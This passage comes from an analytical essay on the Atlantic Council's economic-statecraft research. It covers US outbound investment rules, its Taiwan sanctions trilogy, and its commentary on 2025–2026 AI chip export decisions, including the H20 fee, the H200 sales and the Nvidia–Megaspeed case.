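| Technologies | Broad notifications first; screening of chips only | Chips, AI and quantum technology |
| How deals are handled | Some bans, then case-by-case review of chip investments | Fixed categories of banned and notifiable deals, with no case-by-case review |
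| Passive investment | Notifiable at first; exempt from chip screening | Publicly traded shares mostly exempt |

The largest difference is that the Treasury does not review deals case by case. Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, notifiable or exempt, which saves officials work but gives them less room for judgement. The Treasury also included AI from the start, while Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease had wanted to leave it for later because it was hard to define. The Treasury dealt with that problem partly by relying on the amount of computing power used to train a model. In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into law and extended it to hypersonic systems and supercomputing.

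It is hard to tell how much the paper influenced any of this. CNAS (2024) did draw on its ideas in comments to the Treasury on the draft rule, but the White House was already thinking along similar lines. In 2022, the South China Morning Post quoted Peter Harrell, then a National Security Council official, as wanting "narrowly focused" controls in sectors with clear security risks.

The rule's effect is also uncertain. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease wrote that investment controls could at best slow China, and would fail if the United States acted alone because investors elsewhere would replace American money. In January 2025 the European Commission only recommended that member states review such investments. Bauerle Danzman (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, told Congress's China commission that US investment in China, mostly venture capital, had dropped substantially in recent years.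 This drop came before the rule existed, so a further fall after 2025 would not prove that the rule worked. Kilcrease (2024) asked Congress to require an independent evaluation.

### The Taiwan reports

The center groups three other reports, which it wrote with analysts at Rhodium Group, as its "China Economic Statecraft Trilogy". The heading on the Atlantic Council's *China Economic Spotlight* page is "The Taiwan Trilogy", which describes them better because they focus on sanctions in a crisis over Taiwan and discuss chip controls only as background.

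The series opened in June 2023 with *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, in which Charlie Vest and Agatha Kratz asked what the G7 could do if China put severe pressure on Taiwan without going to war. They drew on roundtables in the United States, the EU and Britain, interviews with officials, and trade and financial data. Their best-known estimate is that sanctions on China's central bank and four largest commercial banks would put at least $3 trillion of trade and investment at immediate risk.

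That figure depends on the large assumption that the four banks' share of cross-border business matched their share of the banking system's foreign assets. Vest and Kratz made this assumption because Chinese banks do not publish how much cross-border business they settle. They call the figure a rough estimate and probably an undercount. It measures disrupted payments, not permanent losses, because many companies would eventually switch to other banks.

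Sanctions on a few small banks would cost the G7 little, but China's military could borrow elsewhere. Vest and Kratz therefore expected governments to target industries where China depends more on the G7 than the G7 does on China. In aerospace, their test case, only 14 of the 82 main suppliers to China's C919 airliner are Chinese, and half of those are joint ventures with foreign firms. Sanctions on China's two big aerospace companies would directly affect about $2.2 billion of G7 exports, but Chinese retaliation could put another $33 billion at risk.

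In *Retaliation and Resilience*, Wright, Kratz and colleagues (2024) examined China's response by studying its past behaviour, new laws, and trade and financial links, and compared two scenarios. In a limited dispute between the United States and China, more than $79 billion of American exports of goods and services would be at risk. If the whole G7 imposed sanctions, about $358 billion of G7 goods exports and at least $460 billion of direct investment in China would be at risk. China would suffer too, since nearly 45 million Chinese jobs depend on demand from the G7.

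For that reason, Wright and colleagues thought Beijing would withhold goods that are hard to replace, such as rare earths, rather than match each measure. The 2025 tariff dispute partly tested this forecast. China matched American tariffs for a time, contrary to the forecast, but it also restricted rare earth exports, which gave it much more leverage.

In the last report, *Avoiding entanglement*, Mingey, Gormley and Wright (2024) examined Brazil, South Korea and Indonesia, which are outside the G7, using their economic links with China, their past sanctions policies and interviews. They estimated that 13 percent of exports across the G20 countries outside the G7, worth $541 billion a year, could face disruption. These countries would find it cheaper to keep trading with China in a moderate crisis, but complying with Western sanctions would probably cost them less in a severe one. Mingey and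 colleagues expected South Korea to side with the G7 more than the others would, especially under President Yoon Suk Yeol, but Yoon lost office within five months of publication.

The trilogy may also overstate how united the G7 would be. Vest and Kratz assumed that most or all of the countries that had sanctioned Russia would act together over Taiwan. CNAS (2026) lists Germany, a G7 member, among the possible partners whose cooperation is "far from guaranteed".

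### The center's slant

In all of this work, the center's writers side with the United States and its allies. The Atlantic Council was open about this in 2021, when it described the center's purpose as a better economic future for those countries and called China the greatest challenge to the United States since the Second World War. The writers argue about how to limit China's technology and at what cost, and largely take for granted that Washington should try. Wright and colleagues discuss Chinese economists' views on sanctions, but mainly to work out how Beijing would respond.

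They also agree that controls work better when allies join, and that badly designed ones hurt American companies. Other parts of the Council hold the same view. In *Designing domestic and multilateral strategies for maintaining technological superiority*, Engelke and Weinstein (2022) blame export rules that the United States imposed alone in 1999 for the fall in its share of world satellite exports from 75 percent in 1995 to 25 percent ten years later. The comparison starts four years before the rules, so they cannot explain all of the fall. Some chip companies that would gain from looser controls give money to the Council, but concern about the costs of controls is common well beyond its donors.

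The papers differ most on how far restrictions should go. Mark and Roberts want to limit them to the most advanced chips and leave the rest of the trade alone. Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease also worry that China's growth in older, simpler chips could drive allied suppliers out of business, and they see investment controls as a way to slow that growth even where the technology is already widely available.

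They also draw different lessons from China's trade with the West. Mark and Roberts argue that this trade gives Beijing a reason to avoid conflict. Vest and Kratz show that it also restrains the G7, because sanctions that would seriously damage China would hurt G7 economies so much that Beijing might not believe the threat.

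## Its commentary on AI chip controls in 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US government banned an AI chip that Nvidia had made for China, allowed it again for a fee, allowed a much stronger one, and then turned to computing power that Chinese companies use remotely. The Atlantic Council published quick reactions to several of these events. The main reactions appeared in Dispatches and Fast Thinking, two series that carry work from across the Council, so they can't be taken as the GeoEconomics Center's view.

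### The H20 and the 15 percent fee

Nvidia made the H20 weak enough to stay within the American limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department decided that the chip no longer complied, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-off, as Brookings recounts. The department reversed its decision in July and promised export licences. In August President Trump, who called the H20 "obsolete", defended a deal under which Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

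Many critics objected more to the fee than to the chip. *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, says the H20 and AMD's MI308 are unlikely to change China's prospects in AI. The greater danger, it argues, is that the administration could use export licences as leverage in deals with private companies. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, complained that the deal made security principles "negotiable for the right fee", and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, also opposed the deal.

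A payment does not reduce any danger the H20 poses to national security, and if the chip poses none, the government has little reason to restrict it. A defender of the deal could reply that a small risk may be worth taking for money, but licensing officials would then be setting prices as well as judging risks. The warning about cronyism in Lipsky's June 2026 essay also applies to this deal.

Fortune (2025) quoted Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, as expecting a backlash that would probably discourage further weakening of the controls, but Trump approved exports of a more powerful chip less than four months later.

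### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-most advanced AI processor. The newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Around the same time, federal prosecutors said they had disrupted a network trafficking in more than $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, including H200s. Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) notes that the prosecutors called these chips a threat to national security just as Trump moved to allow their sale.

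The government then needed a lawful way to collect its share, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. On 13 January 2026 BIS issued a rule permitting the sales, and the next day Trump put a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, so a chip bound for China can enter the United States first and incur the tariff there. CNAS (2026) describes the combination as, in effect, an export fee. The BIS rule also caps sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers, which CNAS estimated could allow sales of almost 900,000 chips.

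The Council's most detailed response, *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, came within days of Trump's announcement. It argues that computing power is the clear American advantage over China in AI. Chinese companies already build models that rival the best American ones, and the country has strong researchers and plenty of data. It also generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024. But in mid-2025 the United States had 74 percent of the world's AI computing power, and China had 14 percent.

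According to the dispatch, H200 sales would shrink that advantage because Chinese companies could link many H200s into clusters that rival Blackwell systems, though at a higher cost, as they already do with weaker Chinese chips. They could then train new models and compete with American firms to sell cloud computing abroad. Limiting sales to approved companies would probably not keep the chips from China's military, since Chinese policy is to join civilian and military technology. Nvidia might also struggle to supply China without leaving American buyers short.

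The dispatch also covers the administration's argument that each H200 sold in China could take revenue from Huawei, leaving it less to spend on better chips, and that the next generation of Chinese AI would run on American hardware. It responds that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips only until Chinese factories caught up, and would then "almost certainly" stop.

That reply depends heavily on how long catching up would take, which the dispatch puts at five to fifteen years. If it took five, the sales would help Chinese AI companies through a short gap and then end, but over fifteen years Nvidia could keep its Chinese customers for a long time, as supporters of the sales want. The Trump administration's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, 200,000 AI chips, supports the claim that China was short of chips but is little help in predicting how fast production would grow.

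The dispatch is also relevant to the Council's independence. Nvidia is a donor and wanted to sell the H200 in China, yet the Council published a direct argument against those sales. One article can't settle whether the Council is independent, and the argument suits some larger donors. Google and Amazon Web Services need the same scarce chips and would have to compete with the Chinese cloud services that the dispatch warns about.

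### Beijing's refusal

The dispatch's main prediction required Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers, but Beijing was obstructing those purchases in early 2026. Chinese authorities had already told companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. According to the South China Morning Post, they also kept blocking the H200 after Washington allowed its export. CSIS's *Export Controls* adds that Nvidia received licences for limited quantities but reportedly expected no meaningful shipments in the near term, because both governments had imposed restrictions.

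The Council dispatch offers two explanations for China's H20 ban. Xi Jinping may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, or he may have been holding out for better chips. His government's refusal of the H200 supports the first explanation, although Beijing may still have hoped for Blackwell chips.

*Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, examined Chinese commentary for and against buying the H200. Commentators weighed faster progress in AI against independence from American suppliers. In April 2026 the AI company DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips, six days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called that prospect "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

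### What the center's own writers covered

The center's named writers approached China in 2026 mainly through trade and diplomacy. Yin, an assistant director at the center, wrote *As the Trump-Xi summit draws closer, trade uncertainty still looms large* for its weekly newsletter. She argued that tariffs on more than half of Chinese imports, unimaginable before 2018, had become normal. In a May podcast (Atlantic Council, 2026), she and Lipsky asked Lingling Wei, the *Wall Street Journal*'s chief China correspondent, what would shape Trump's coming visit to Beijing.

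Yin also contributed to a preview of the September summit in Washington, along with Beth Baltzan, Stephen Vaughn and Jeremy Mark, who had co-written the center's 2023 chip brief. The Atlantic Council lists AI governance, trade and China's economic troubles among the preview's subjects. Melanie Hart of the Global China Hub published another preview the same day and expected the meeting to depend on a few issues, including AI safety, Taiwan and trade.

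The 2023 brief is still a better guide to the center's thinking on chips than any of these. Mark and Roberts wrote it before Nvidia announced the H200, but their reasoning counts against the sale because that chip exceeds the limits they were defending. Their preference for narrow controls gives less support to a ban on the H20.

A third Council program, the GeoTech Center, treats chips as one part of a larger system. Brackett (2026) wrote the brief *Supply chain* for the Council's commission on AI. She includes data, code, infrastructure and skilled people in the AI supply chain alongside chips, but warns policymakers against defining it too broadly.

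### Remote access

Instead of buying chips, a Chinese company can rent time on them in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia. It sends its data over the internet and gets back a trained model. In early 2026 this was generally legal, even for chips the company could not have imported.

Members of Congress were already discussing limits on such rentals in January 2026, the same month BIS opened the way for H200 sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* found that the two developments sent "mixed signals" about what Washington wanted. A US rule on remote access followed in November.

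The two policies are easier to reconcile if the aim is to keep China from using the very best chips, because Washington could sell the H200 and still stop Chinese companies from renting Blackwells. The policies are harder to reconcile if the aim is the largest possible lead in total computing power, which was the dispatch's focus, because it then matters little whether a Chinese company owns a chip or rents it. National shares such as the dispatch's 74 and 14 percent can also mislead, since a count by location would credit a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia to Malaysia.

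### The Nvidia–Megaspeed case

In November 2026 a personal scandal became part of the argument over chips. News organisations reported that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia hardware, and that she was suspected of working for the Chinese government. He resigned on 12 November (AP, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns*, 2026). Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, and its shares fell 10 percent before the market opened.

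The public evidence for espionage was thin. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Affair Scandal With Alleged Chinese Spy* (2026), the *New York Times* reported a second affair, with an Nvidia executive who worked under Jensen Huang, but the Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports. Megaspeed said it took its duties under US export law "extremely seriously" and would cooperate with the government. It also said that former executive Alice Huang had left in 2025 and had no current role, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left Firm In 2025* (2026).

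Separately, the Commerce Department acted on the suspicion that Megaspeed passed chips to China. It put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List on the day that Nvidia reinstated Huang, less than two weeks after he resigned, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*. A listing is weaker than a conviction because officials need only reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted against US security interests. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, noted that Megaspeed might still be able to obtain less powerful processors despite the listing.

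Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Senators asked how Nvidia's chips might have reached China and how many had. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, its fellow Chris McGuire discusses the questions that the testimony left open.

The Atlantic Council published three short pieces on the case. The first two came out minutes apart on the afternoon of the resignation. *Beyond the spy scandal* (2026) treats the case as a problem of export controls and corporate security, and its subtitle urges Washington to help companies protect their technology from foreign threats. *What Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit means for Washington, Wall Street, and Beijing* (2026) collects experts' reactions on security, markets and relations with China. *Huang is back at Nvidia* (2026), published on 24 November, discusses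 the calls in Congress for a tougher crackdown on chip exports.

The second piece shows the risk of writing so fast. Its subtitle refers to "the Nvidia espionage incident", which treats an allegation as a fact. Ruwitch (2026) was more careful that morning in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal*, written for NPR, citing reports that Huang "may have had" an affair with an "alleged" spy. But NPR also said the reports had quickly ended his career, and he had his job back before the end of the month.

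### Where the institutes disagree

Researchers at the main Washington institutes disagree about whether withholding chips makes China a stronger competitor. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues for selling because, without American chips, China will develop its own faster and the United States will lose its lead. CSIS also holds that the controls have sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency, and it opposes expanding them further. The Council's dispatch assumes that China will build its own industry in any case, so sales would only help it in the meantime.

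The events of 2026 bear on this factual disagreement. Beijing turned away American chips when it could have had them, so it is hard to believe that more sales would now slow its effort. Brookings might answer that the controls persuaded Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and that by 2026 it was too late to change course. A later Brookings article does conclude that the United States is out of China's AI chip market. But China's campaign to recruit foreign chip engineers began before the October 2022 controls, so those controls can explain at most part of its ambition.

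Chatham House thought the H20 was too weak to matter much, while the Council's dispatch and CNAS described the H200 as a large gain for China. All three assessments of the chips can be right, because the H200 is far more powerful than the H20.

Other disputes are about goals, so better data would not end them. People who want the widest possible gap in computing power will oppose most sales, while those who want American companies to supply the world will accept many. Chatham House's objection to selling licences would stand even if every H20 proved harmless.

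Besides limiting China's access to chips, the original policy was meant to stop China from building its own chipmaking machines, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Selling H200s leaves that second aim in place, so a person could support the sale and still want strict controls on chipmaking equipment.

Enforcement offers more room for agreement. CSIS opposes new controls, but it could still support stopping smugglers from breaking the existing ones. Smuggling also weakens the case for either banning or licensing sales, since a ban keeps fewer chips out of China and licensed sales bring in less money if buyers can get the same chips illegally. Axios cites a *Financial Times* report from July 2025 that more than $1 billion of banned chips had entered China through the black market.

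### Quick reactions and shipment records

The Council's short pieces help readers work out what a decision might mean while officials are still explaining it. A month before the tariff provided an answer, the H200 dispatch raised the question of how the government could legally charge its fee. But the dispatch takes all its figures from other sources, and readers who want to know how many chips have reached China need a different kind of research.

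C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, published an example on 9 September. Its analysts searched six months of government records and trade data for diverted chips and found a consistent pattern of movement. They counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so they consider their total almost certainly an undercount. They also examined who ultimately owned Megaspeed and found a complicated network of owners who may have ties to China.

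The C4ADS report cites $4.6 billion in imports by Megaspeed from 2022 to 2025. That figure does not measure how much reached China, and buying Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia is not in itself illegal. But if even a quarter of those imports had gone on to China, Megaspeed alone would have moved more than $1 billion of chips, as much as the *Financial Times* figure for the whole black market. C4ADS had drawn attention to the company two months before the scandal made it widely known.
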